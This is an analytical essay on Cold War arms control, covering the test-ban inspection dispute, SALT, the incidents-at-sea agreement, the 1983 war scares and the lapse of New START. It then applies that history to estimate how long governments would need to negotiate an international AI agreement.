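Bad data made the dispute worse. In January 1959 the White House's science advisers announced, based on the previous year's American underground tests, that many more earthquakes would be indistinguishable from explosions than the Geneva experts had thought. Soviet scientists challenged the new numbers, and Burr and Montford explain that they were right because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. The work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. In the meantime Eisenhower's science adviser told him that detecting the smallest tests reliably might require inspecting some 1,700 tremors a year. Another worry was a theory that a government could muffle an explosion by setting it off in an enormous cavity. A scientist who reviewed the theory found it sound but doubted that anyone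 would dig a hole of a million cubic metres to hide a ten-kiloton test.

By 1962 better research had lowered the American estimates, and the American demand for inspections fell with them. Burr and Montford's documents and the letters between the leaders give the following yearly figures for inspections on Soviet territory:

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | about 20 | 3 |
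| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Khrushchev's offer of December 1962 was a concession compared with his position a year earlier, but it only returned to what he had offered in 1960. It also rested on his mistaken belief that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat, two days after the end of the missile crisis, that two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy replied on 28 December 1962, in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. No American record of the conversation exists, though Dean's interpreter supported him. Khrushchev may have thought that he was accepting an American offer and that the Americans then withdrew it.

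Talks in New York in January 1963 failed over the number of inspections. Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five, but the Soviet side would not go above three. In a joint letter of 15 April, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and Macmillan wrote that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve". They also saw that the two sides had reached their numbers by different reasoning. The Western figure was an estimate of how many visits would deter cheating. Khrushchev told Kennedy that he thought inspection unnecessary and offered a few visits only for the sake of agreement, a position that gave no reason to consider seven better than three.

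Khrushchev also suspected that the inspectors would be spies. He had some reason to, since Eisenhower had welcomed inspection partly as a way to get qualified observers into a closed country. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Even a compromise on the number of inspections might not have saved the complete ban. The negotiators still disagreed about how large an area the inspectors could search, who could serve on their teams and what kind of tremor would justify a visit. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number first and leave these matters for later, but Kennedy and Macmillan thought a number was meaningless until these matters were settled.

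Kennedy also had to consider the Senate, where a treaty would need the approval of two thirds of the members present. His Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that the United States needed to keep testing in every environment to stay ahead. By then some people outside government thought the United States was demanding too much. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* commented in early 1963 that progress in seismology had made the insistence on inspections look unwarranted. The senators whose votes Kennedy needed were more likely to complain that seven inspections were too few.

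The April letter offered to send senior envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev eventually agreed to receive them. On 10 June 1963, at American University in Washington, Kennedy announced the talks, called for reducing Cold War tensions and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Khrushchev praised the speech as the best by any American president since Roosevelt, but four days later he again ruled out inspections. Then, on 2 July, he proposed to ban tests everywhere except underground, so the two sides no longer had to agree on inspections. The envoys began work on 15 July and initialled the treaty ten days later.

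### Fear, preparation and shared interest

Letters the two leaders wrote soon after the crisis offer some evidence that it frightened them into learning. In his letter of 19 December 1962, Khrushchev spoke of thermonuclear catastrophe and suggested that, with Cuba settled, a test ban ought to be much simpler. Kennedy replied that perhaps only those who controlled nuclear weapons fully understood the devastation they would cause. Burr and Montford also think that the dangers of the crisis increased both sides' interest in a test ban. The case is stronger still for the hotline, because the leaders had just experienced the problem it was meant to solve, and within weeks the American government had separated the idea from a stalled disarmament plan.

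Fear explains the test ban less well. In the months right after the crisis, the two sides still could not agree on a number of inspections, and until late spring Khrushchev refused a treaty that left out underground tests. Kennedy had already been working for a ban since taking office, which fits the IGCC finding that arms control follows a crisis when leaders already believe in it. The crisis also seems to have persuaded him of the value of military strength as well as restraint. In November 1962 he told Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, that the United States had prevailed because its forces were superior, and that the West should therefore strengthen them.

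Negotiators could finish the treaty in ten days because they had a draft from the previous August and a long record of each other's objections. Both governments had also proposed a hotline before the crisis. Measured from the first formal proposals, the hotline took fourteen months and the test ban more than eight years. In the 281 days after the crisis, the two governments completed an agreement they had already largely worked out, so that period is a poor guide to how long they would need to design one after a crisis. But the existing draft does not explain why Khrushchev accepted in July 1963 what he had refused in August 1962.

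Part of the answer may be that both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that American and Soviet leaders used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance that might also lead to war. In 1963 the most sensitive challenge was West Germany. The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb, and Cameron, following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, traces the Berlin crises largely to that fear. A country that signed the test ban would find it much harder to develop a weapon. The talks also produced an unwritten understanding that West Germany would have less reason to want nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union left West Berlin alone, and that West Berlin would be safer if West Germany stayed without them. The United States reassured the West Germans by committing to keep a sizeable force in their country.

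China mattered at least as much to Kennedy. American officials hoped that a treaty would press China to give up its nuclear programme, or at least isolate the country. Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, had instructions to find out whether Moscow might even take joint action against the programme. Khrushchev showed no interest, but he was quarrelling bitterly with China's leaders in those same weeks of July. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to show that China was almost alone in refusing it.

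Cameron's account explains why two countries would write a treaty that restrained others more than themselves. It does not explain the hotline, which had no effect on anyone's ability to build a bomb. The Soviet interest in stopping new nuclear powers also cannot explain by itself why Khrushchev signed a test ban when he did, because that interest was not new. State Department analysts had already guessed in 1958 that Moscow saw a test ban as an easy way to discourage new nuclear powers, and the partial ban that Khrushchev rejected in 1962 would have served that purpose as well as the one he signed. Cameron recognises this, and in his account Kennedy could deal with the German question only after Cuba, because the failure there had convinced Khrushchev that confrontation was not working.

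The crisis played a smaller role than it is usually given. It discredited a Soviet policy that had stood in the way of agreements both governments had reasons to want. It is impossible to know whether the quarrel with China would have led Khrushchev to the same treaty without the crisis, but the long delay before he changed his position suggests that the quarrel had some influence.

### Testing after the treaty

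The treaty ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere and greatly reduced fallout. It did little to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford think it even helped the superpowers develop new weapons, because underground testing became routine. McNamara, the US secretary of defence, told the Senate that the treaty might increase the American lead, since the United States was better at testing underground. The Joint Chiefs supported it on condition that the government kept up its test programme and improved its monitoring of compliance. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963.

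The rules for underground tests were also hard to keep. The treaty forbids any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that sets it off. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute in Washington, published documents showing that American and Soviet tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders.

France and China refused to sign the treaty. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, still thinks the treaty helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, because testing underground costs much more. Governments did not agree on the text of a complete ban until 1996, 33 years after Kennedy and Khrushchev had given up on the inspections it needed.

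## Later Cold War agreements, how long they took and what prompted them

Kennedy and Khrushchev could finish the test ban soon after the Cuban missile crisis because their negotiators had already spent years on it. Most later agreements did not follow such a crisis. The table lists the main ones up to 1988. Each interval starts from the first formal talks or draft, except for the last agreement, where it starts from a proposal because that is the only clear starting point.

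| Agreement | What prompted it | Start of talks | Signature | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Fear that many more countries would build the bomb, sharpened by China's first test in 1964 | August 1965 | July 1968 | almost 3 years |
| Accident Measures Agreement | General worry about accidental war | November 1969, beside the SALT talks | September 1971 | 1 year 10 months |
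| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Collisions and mock attacks between the two navies | October 1971 (proposed March 1968) | May 1972 | 7 months |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty | The cost and danger of a race in missiles and missile defences | November 1969 (discussed in 1967) | May 1972 | 2 years 6 months |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Worry about accidental war, taken up at the 1985 summit | January 1987 (informal talks from 1986) | September 1987 | 8 months |
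| INF Treaty | New Soviet missiles aimed at Europe and NATO's plan to answer them | November 1981 (broken off from 1983 to 1985) | December 1987 | 6 years |
| Launch notification agreement | No single event; it extended a promise of 1971 | Proposed by the United States in November 1982 | May 1988 | 5½ years from the proposal |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, SALT I with the ABM Treaty, and the INF Treaty limited weapons. The other agreements were confidence-building measures, which usually took less time once formal talks began. But the comparison depends heavily on the starting date. The two navies took seven months to agree on rules for their ships, after the Soviet government had taken more than two and a half years to accept the invitation to talk.

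### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first limits on long-range nuclear weapons. President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, discussed the idea at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The Americans were worried about anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are built to shoot down incoming missiles. They feared that if one side defended its cities, the other would build enough extra missiles to overwhelm the defence, and both would have spent heavily without becoming safer. Kosygin was unpersuaded and found it strange to object to weapons that protected people.

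A year later the Soviet government had agreed to negotiate, which Johnson announced on 1 July 1968 at the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two governments had not yet announced a date or place when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August. The invasion postponed the talks indefinitely, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*. The Soviet foreign ministry offered to begin again on 20 January 1969, the day Nixon took office. His government then spent nine months preparing, and the first session opened in Helsinki on 17 November. The crisis therefore delayed arms control, though the Americans' own preparations account for much of the lost time.

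During those nine months Nixon's staff worked on how to check compliance, a problem Kennedy had failed to solve. In July 1969 they set up a Verification Panel to study whether the United States could monitor Soviet forces under an agreement. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, the panel later became the main forum for every technical aspect of the talks. By then both countries had satellites that could photograph the other's territory. A missile silo is a large concrete structure that takes many months to build, and a missile submarine has to be assembled in a shipyard, so analysts could count both from satellite photographs without sending inspectors into the Soviet Union. The two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's means of checking, which in effect meant accepting continued satellite surveillance.

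The dependence on satellites shaped what the agreement could limit. SALT I consisted of two documents, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty restricted each side's missile defences to a few sites, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the freeze left the United States with 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union with 1,618, and capped their submarine launch tubes at 710 and 950 respectively. Satellites could see launchers but not the warheads inside a missile's nose. Both countries were learning to fit several warheads to one missile and aim each at a different target, and the agreement left them free to do so. Krepon points out that neither the Pentagon nor the Soviet General Staff would have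 accepted anything stricter.

The United States could accept the unequal numbers because it had more bombers and was ahead in fitting missiles with multiple warheads. The Soviet Union had caught up, so it could accept a freeze. In 1962 a freeze would have preserved a large American lead, and Khrushchev had feared that inspectors would discover how weak his forces were. By 1969 his successors had much less weakness to hide. Krepon counts this nominal acceptance of a rough balance among the foundations of arms control. He notes that Kennedy was the last president to recommend a treaty to the Senate by arguing that it would extend American superiority.

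These two changes explain the timing of SALT much better than any scare in the late 1960s does. The Cuban crisis may still have contributed indirectly. Many historians think that the humiliation of withdrawing the missiles strengthened the Soviet resolve to catch up, although Soviet planners had begun the build-up earlier. If so, the crisis helped to bring about the first strategic limits by accelerating the arms race. Sokov (2025) describes a more positive effect in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, arguing that both sides took care after Cuba to avoid even a small direct clash, and that this caution made arms control considerably easier. His account explains why talks were possible over a long period better than it explains why they began in 1969 and not in 1965.

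SALT also fits poorly with the theory that leaders revise their deepest beliefs only after a grave shock. Kosygin rejected the argument against missile defence in 1967, but his government signed a treaty based on it five years later. In between, missile defence technology proved disappointing, experts talked at length, and the Soviet Union armed America's enemy in the Vietnam War, but none of these developments came close to causing a nuclear disaster.

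### The accident agreement

In the early SALT sessions, the delegates found that they both worried about nuclear war starting by accident. The worry had some basis, since American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. The delegations set up two working groups, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the hotline. Both groups finished by the summer of 1971, well before the main negotiation, and the two governments signed the resulting agreements on 30 September.

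The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* requires each government to maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If an unexplained incident might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, a government must notify the other at once and try to disable or destroy the weapon concerned. It must also notify the other at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something interferes with those systems, and war could result. Each side must give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory towards the other. The two governments send urgent messages mainly by the hotline. The agreement has no expiry date.

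Nearly every duty in the agreement leaves room for judgement, because a government must first decide that an event could create a risk of war. The agreement provides for consultations but not inspections, and neither side had to give up a weapon. These features made it easy to negotiate, but they also mean that its value in an emergency depends on whether a frightened government with only minutes to act chooses to report its own malfunction to an enemy.

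### Collisions at sea

The agreement on incidents at sea comes closest, of the later agreements, to the common idea of learning from near-misses. American and Soviet warships followed each other closely throughout the 1960s. Ships bumped, aircraft flew low over decks, and crews practised attacks on each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. An officer who misread such a manoeuvre might have opened fire, and many of the ships carried nuclear weapons.

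The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in March 1968. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. Smith explains in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that they needed only two sessions of nine days each because naval staffs kept the discussion practical and away from politics. The navy secretary, John Warner, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May, the day before SALT I was signed.

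The rules require ships to steer clear of the other navy's formations, avoid manoeuvring in busy sea lanes and keep a safe distance when watching another ship. Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over them. Each navy must warn of dangerous activities three to five days in advance. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

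Complaints go through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and officers from both navies meet once a year to review the year's incidents. This means that people who understand ships handle the incidents. A captain who behaves recklessly knows that the other navy will report it to his superiors, with photographs. The annual review also helps both navies retain what they have learned when admirals and presidents change.

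In 1985 John Lehman, then the US navy secretary, said that incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s", according to the Federation of American Scientists. He ran one of the two navies and had no control group, so his remark can't establish how much of the fall the agreement caused. Still, he served in an administration deeply suspicious of the Soviet Union and had no obvious motive to flatter it.

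Tension between the two governments also strained the agreement, even though it was a technical arrangement between professionals. In April 1980, a few months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the American landing ship Harlan County went to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) reports that the United States then alleged six violations in eight days, followed by two more. The American chief of naval operations considered postponing the annual review, but the agreement survived the dispute and outlasted the Soviet Union.

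### The scares of 1983

By 1983 US-Soviet relations were worse than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire, and NATO was about to place new missiles in Western Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

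On the night of 26 September, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new and that ground radar showed nothing. He reported the warning as a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the glare of rocket engines.

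This is among the most famous near-misses of the nuclear age, but it did not change American policy at the time because the Americans did not know about it. It became public only in the 1990s. Soviet engineers had a fault to correct, but the two governments had no shared experience to learn from.

Able Archer, a NATO exercise in early November 1983, was different because some of the alarm reached Washington. Headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, which was hard to distinguish from preparing to use them. Soviet intelligence had been collecting signs of a surprise attack for two years, and the Soviet military put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Sokov writes that Moscow apparently thought the exercise was preparation for an attack.

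Historians dispute how close the world came to war. In 1984 the CIA judged that Soviet leaders did not believe conflict was imminent and that much of their alarm was propaganda. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the same episode with more evidence and reached nearly the opposite view, that the United States might unwittingly have put relations on a hair trigger. The government kept that report secret until 2015. The historian Simon Miles searched the archives of the Soviet Union's allies and argued in 2020 that the war scare was largely a myth, because the people who supposedly expected an attack had not acted as if they did. His evidence is stronger on what Soviet allies were told and how the forces behaved than on the private fears of a few elderly, ailing leaders in the Kremlin, and the relevant Soviet files remain mostly closed.

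Reagan's reaction is easier to document. On 18 November, a week after the exercise ended, he wrote in his diary that the Soviet leaders were so afraid of attack that the United States should assure them nobody intended one. In his memoirs he recalled his surprise at learning that many of them genuinely feared America. On 16 January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the interests that ordinary Russians and Americans shared. Able Archer does not seem to explain all of this. The most alarming intelligence, from a KGB officer who spied for Britain, seems to have reached Reagan only in 1984. In October 1983, before the exercise, he had written that a television film about nuclear war depressed him. He had also been saying since 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won, so the scares appear to have changed his view of the Soviet leaders more than his view of nuclear weapons.

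There was no immediate diplomatic result. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles on 23 November 1983, as the first of the new American missiles arrived, and did not return until 1985. By then Mikhail Gorbachev was coming to power. Krepon credits what followed to the pairing of Gorbachev and Reagan, who both wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and to Gorbachev's knowledge that military spending was crushing the Soviet economy. In 1986 the Soviet government first accepted inspections on its own territory, which Khrushchev had refused. The INF Treaty of December 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors watched as the two countries destroyed them.

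Sokov treats the mid-1980s, like 1963, as a favourable time just after a crisis, when adversaries want to steady their relationship. The comparison has some merit, but it is loose. The test ban came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, while the treaty came four years after Able Archer, and the Soviet Union changed leaders twice in those four years. The scare may have prepared Reagan to deal with Gorbachev, but it could not have brought Gorbachev to power.

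### Scares without agreements, and agreements without scares

The United States also had false warnings. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had let a training scenario run on the live system. On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, a faulty computer chip made displays show growing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. In each case officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles and stood the forces down.

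The military moved its software tests to a separate site and improved its error checking, a useful form of simple learning. No new agreement with Moscow followed. Brezhnev complained to President Carter about the first incident, and the American government resented the complaint, although the two countries had promised in 1971 to tell each other about such malfunctions if they could lead to war. A few weeks after the first alarm, Soviet troops went into Afghanistan. Carter responded by setting aside SALT II, the treaty he and Brezhnev had signed in June 1979 to succeed the 1972 limits, and the Senate never approved it. There was less arms control after one of the worst false alarms of the Cold War than before it, for reasons unrelated to the alarm.

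Governments also agreed to several restraints without a crisis to prompt them. The Antarctic Treaty of December 1959 banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent, and allowed any of the twelve original parties to inspect any station there. It grew out of a successful year of scientific cooperation and concern that rival territorial claims might lead to conflict. Diplomats began preparatory talks in 1958 and finished the treaty in about eighteen months. The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit or on the moon, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 banned placing weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor. *The Washington Summit*, a Los Angeles Times list of agreements since 1959, records 68 signatories to the Seabed Treaty.

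These treaties are the best historical evidence that rivals can act before a disaster. As critics often point out, the rivals gave up little by signing them, since nobody badly wanted a missile base in Antarctica or on the seabed. A warhead in orbit was harder to control and aim than one in a silo, and submarines hid missiles better than the ocean floor did. But this may also explain why it helps to act early. Once an army has built a weapon, trained people to use it and planned around it, someone with influence will argue for keeping it.

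Space is a less clear-cut case than the others. Sputnik had alarmed Americans in 1957, and in July 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, damaging several satellites. The 1963 test ban dealt with explosions in space. The 1967 treaty prevented countries from stationing weapons in orbit, which none had yet done.

### How much was luck

Everything so far assumes that the superpowers survived long enough to learn because they controlled their weapons reasonably well. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested this assumption in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared two views. One held that a well-run organisation can make a dangerous technology very safe through training, discipline and backup systems. The other, which follows the sociologist Charles Perrow, held that complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly will eventually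 fail in ways nobody foresaw, and that backups add new ways to fail. Sagan expected the record of the American nuclear forces to support the first view, but he found many more close calls than he had expected and concluded that the record fitted the second better.

Several false alarms took place during the Cuban crisis. One night in October 1962, a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in neighbouring Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signalled pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

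The French scholar Benoît Pelopidas takes the objection further. He argues that people count each escape as proof that the weapons were under control, even when the outcome depended on something nobody controlled. During the same crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force Soviet submarines to the surface near Cuba. The Americans did not know that each submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, so Kennedy could not have taken those weapons into account, however prudently he managed the confrontation.

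Simple arithmetic suggests that surviving the Cold War is weak evidence that the risk of nuclear war was low. If the risk had been one in a thousand each year, the chance of getting through 45 years without a nuclear war would have been about 96 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would still have been about 40 per cent. Survival therefore somewhat favours the lower figure, but it doesn't come close to ruling out the higher one. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. At the lower of those odds, the chance of getting through three such crises without war would be about 30 per cent.

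Defenders of the record reply that most close calls were unlikely to end in war. A false warning leads to war only if other sensors confirm it or are ignored, officers pass it upwards, and a leader orders an attack that will probably destroy his own country. In 1979 and 1980 the checks worked within minutes. Petrov was there by design rather than by luck, since somebody had decided to put a human being between the satellites and the leadership. Leaders who came near the decision to attack, including Kennedy and Khrushchev, were extremely reluctant to make it.

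This reply works well for calm periods but less well for a crisis like the last week of October 1962, when the safeguards stop being independent of one another. Officers who expect an attack are more likely to believe a false warning, and leaders have delegated authority or have less time to check. The reply shows that a count of near-misses exaggerates the danger, but not that the danger was small. Citing the Cold War as proof that rivals learn in time means reasoning from a single case, which nobody could have written about if it had ended in nuclear war.

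### How the limits lapsed

The two governments did not retain what they had learned. President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002. In Krepon's account, that decision began the unravelling of arms control, to which both countries contributed. Putin, who resented the treaty's end and the expansion of NATO, authorised flight tests of a missile that the INF Treaty prohibited. President Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty in response, and it ended in August 2019. The treaty had created a special commission to settle suspected violations, but Sokov faults both governments for relying mainly on occasional meetings and public accusations instead. He does not claim that the commission would have saved the treaty.

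New START, signed in 2010, was then the only treaty still limiting the two largest arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian nuclear forces without an agreed cap for the first time in more than fifty years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. Trump ignored the offer and asked for a new treaty that would include China, but China refused to join.

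The decline is older and wider than these two treaties. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues reviewed 128 arms control agreements and found 17 from the 1990s that gave an independent body the means to verify compliance, but none from the 2000s. They conclude that such verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Sokov, of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, argues that trust is unnecessary and that distrust is the reason to have a verified treaty. SALT supports his view, since under Nixon and Brezhnev the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check each other's compliance during a proxy war.

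Sokov's own explanation is that governments stopped trying to negotiate. The superpowers were negotiating for all but about five years between 1969 and 1991, but for only about five years in the three decades that followed. He also thinks the fear of escalation that followed the Cuban missile crisis has worn off, so governments are again as willing to accept risk as they were in the 1950s. He worries that they may have to go through another confrontation like the one in 1962 before they relearn what their predecessors knew.

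So far in 2026, the United States, Russia and China have mostly agreed that they should talk. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that negotiations to replace New START should already have begun and would take a long time, as Dave DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated what Reagan and Gorbachev had said in 1985, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the three leaders' statement contained no steps towards limits, and that Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reports that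 Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers. After the summit a Kremlin aide, Yuri Ushakov, said that no three-way consultations were scheduled yet, according to the Russian outlet Life.ru.

Some of the more modest agreements have lasted better than the limits on weapons. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that Russia and the United States still carry out a range of Cold War measures to reduce nuclear risk. Their risk reduction centres are staffed around the clock. On 11 September 2001 the Americans used theirs to assure Moscow that the alert of US forces was not directed at Russia. However, Sokov describes the Vienna Document, under which European states exchange information about their armies, as practically inoperative. China has very few such arrangements with the United States, although it voluntarily gave advance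 notice of its missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

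## How much time an AI race leaves for negotiation

An agreement on AI can prevent harm only if governments recognise the danger, negotiate and put the agreement into practice before the window for agreement closes. Written as a condition:

*time to recognise + time to negotiate + time to implement < window for agreement*

The count starts with the event that alarms people, because leaders may need weeks or months to work out what it meant. By this count, the hotline took 306 days: 45 until the United States proposed it in Geneva, 190 more until both sides signed, and 71 more until the line began operating.

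Preparation can shorten each of the three terms on the left. Officials recognise a danger sooner if they have decided what to look for. They negotiate faster if they already have a draft, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would set a threshold of computing power in advance. Developers who went above it would face audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause their work if the risks were unacceptable. Implementation is quicker if the two sides have already tested their verification methods together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped later arms control. In it, American and Soviet scientists worked on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. But preparation does much less to change what governments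 want, and no draft would have made Khrushchev want inspectors.

Recognizing a crisis may also take longer with AI than it did with the missiles in Cuba, which a spy plane could photograph. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models mathematically what happens when AI helps develop better AI. The model centers on a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is above one, the effects of each improvement compound from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below one, they die away because further progress gets harder faster than AI's help grows. In this model, the number can pass one before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can also be rapid while the number is still below one. A government that waited for visible acceleration could therefore lose some of the time it had to negotiate.

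### An estimate of negotiating time

In 2023 Oliver Guest, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how long the United States and China would need for an ambitious AI agreement. The agreement would ban training runs (the computations that produce new models) likely to create powerful systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Inspectors and mechanisms built into chips would check compliance.

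Guest thought governments would accept such a burden only after a *risk awareness moment*, a point after which the relevant people are so concerned about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible, though not inevitable. The term is broader than "warning shot" because it also covers concern that builds slowly or that follows a speech or a scientific result rather than an accident. He thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that his agreement would need such a moment among policymakers in at least one of the two countries, and about a 60 per cent chance that it would need one among the general public in at least one of them.

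Guest estimated the length of the talks from five groups of past agreements, weighting each group by how relevant he thought it was to AI.

| Group of agreements | Weight | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet and US-Russian agreements on strategic nuclear weapons | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons (SALT I, the INF Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty) | 20% | 3.9 years |
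| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. Much of it comes from the safeguards agreements, under which countries without nuclear weapons let international inspectors check their nuclear industries. Guest timed these agreements from the date a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the date its safeguards took effect, and the other groups from the first formal talks or written proposal to signature. Without the safeguards agreements, and with the other weights in the same proportions, the average falls to 3.3 years.

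Guest then lowered his figure to about four years, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to hurry. He also thought that language models might help negotiators find compromises and that preparatory work would save a little time. Other factors pointed to a longer time, because AI is harder to verify than many of the weapons in his sample and countries have made fewer agreements since the Cold War ended. His 90 per cent interval runs from two to eight years, counted from the risk awareness moment.

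Guest's estimate has several weaknesses, some of which he points out himself. SALT I belongs to two of the groups, which makes the data look more consistent than they are. The weights and adjustments are personal judgements, and the sample contains only completed agreements, not failed talks. The four-year estimate applies only if Washington and Beijing negotiate seriously, and he saw only a 40 per cent chance of that even after a risk awareness moment in both countries and a hard campaign by specialists. He was also optimistic about implementation, giving a 70 per cent chance that within six months of signing, the agreement would be in force or the parties would mostly be following it. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but it did not take effect until April 1997.

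Guest did not estimate how long the window would be, so his study cannot show whether four years is short enough.

### The pace of AI

The most widely used measure of AI's pace comes from METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

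METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In March 2026 it also corrected its statistical method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. On WeirdML, another set of coding problems, similar estimates gave a doubling time of about five months but horizons almost four times as long as METR's.

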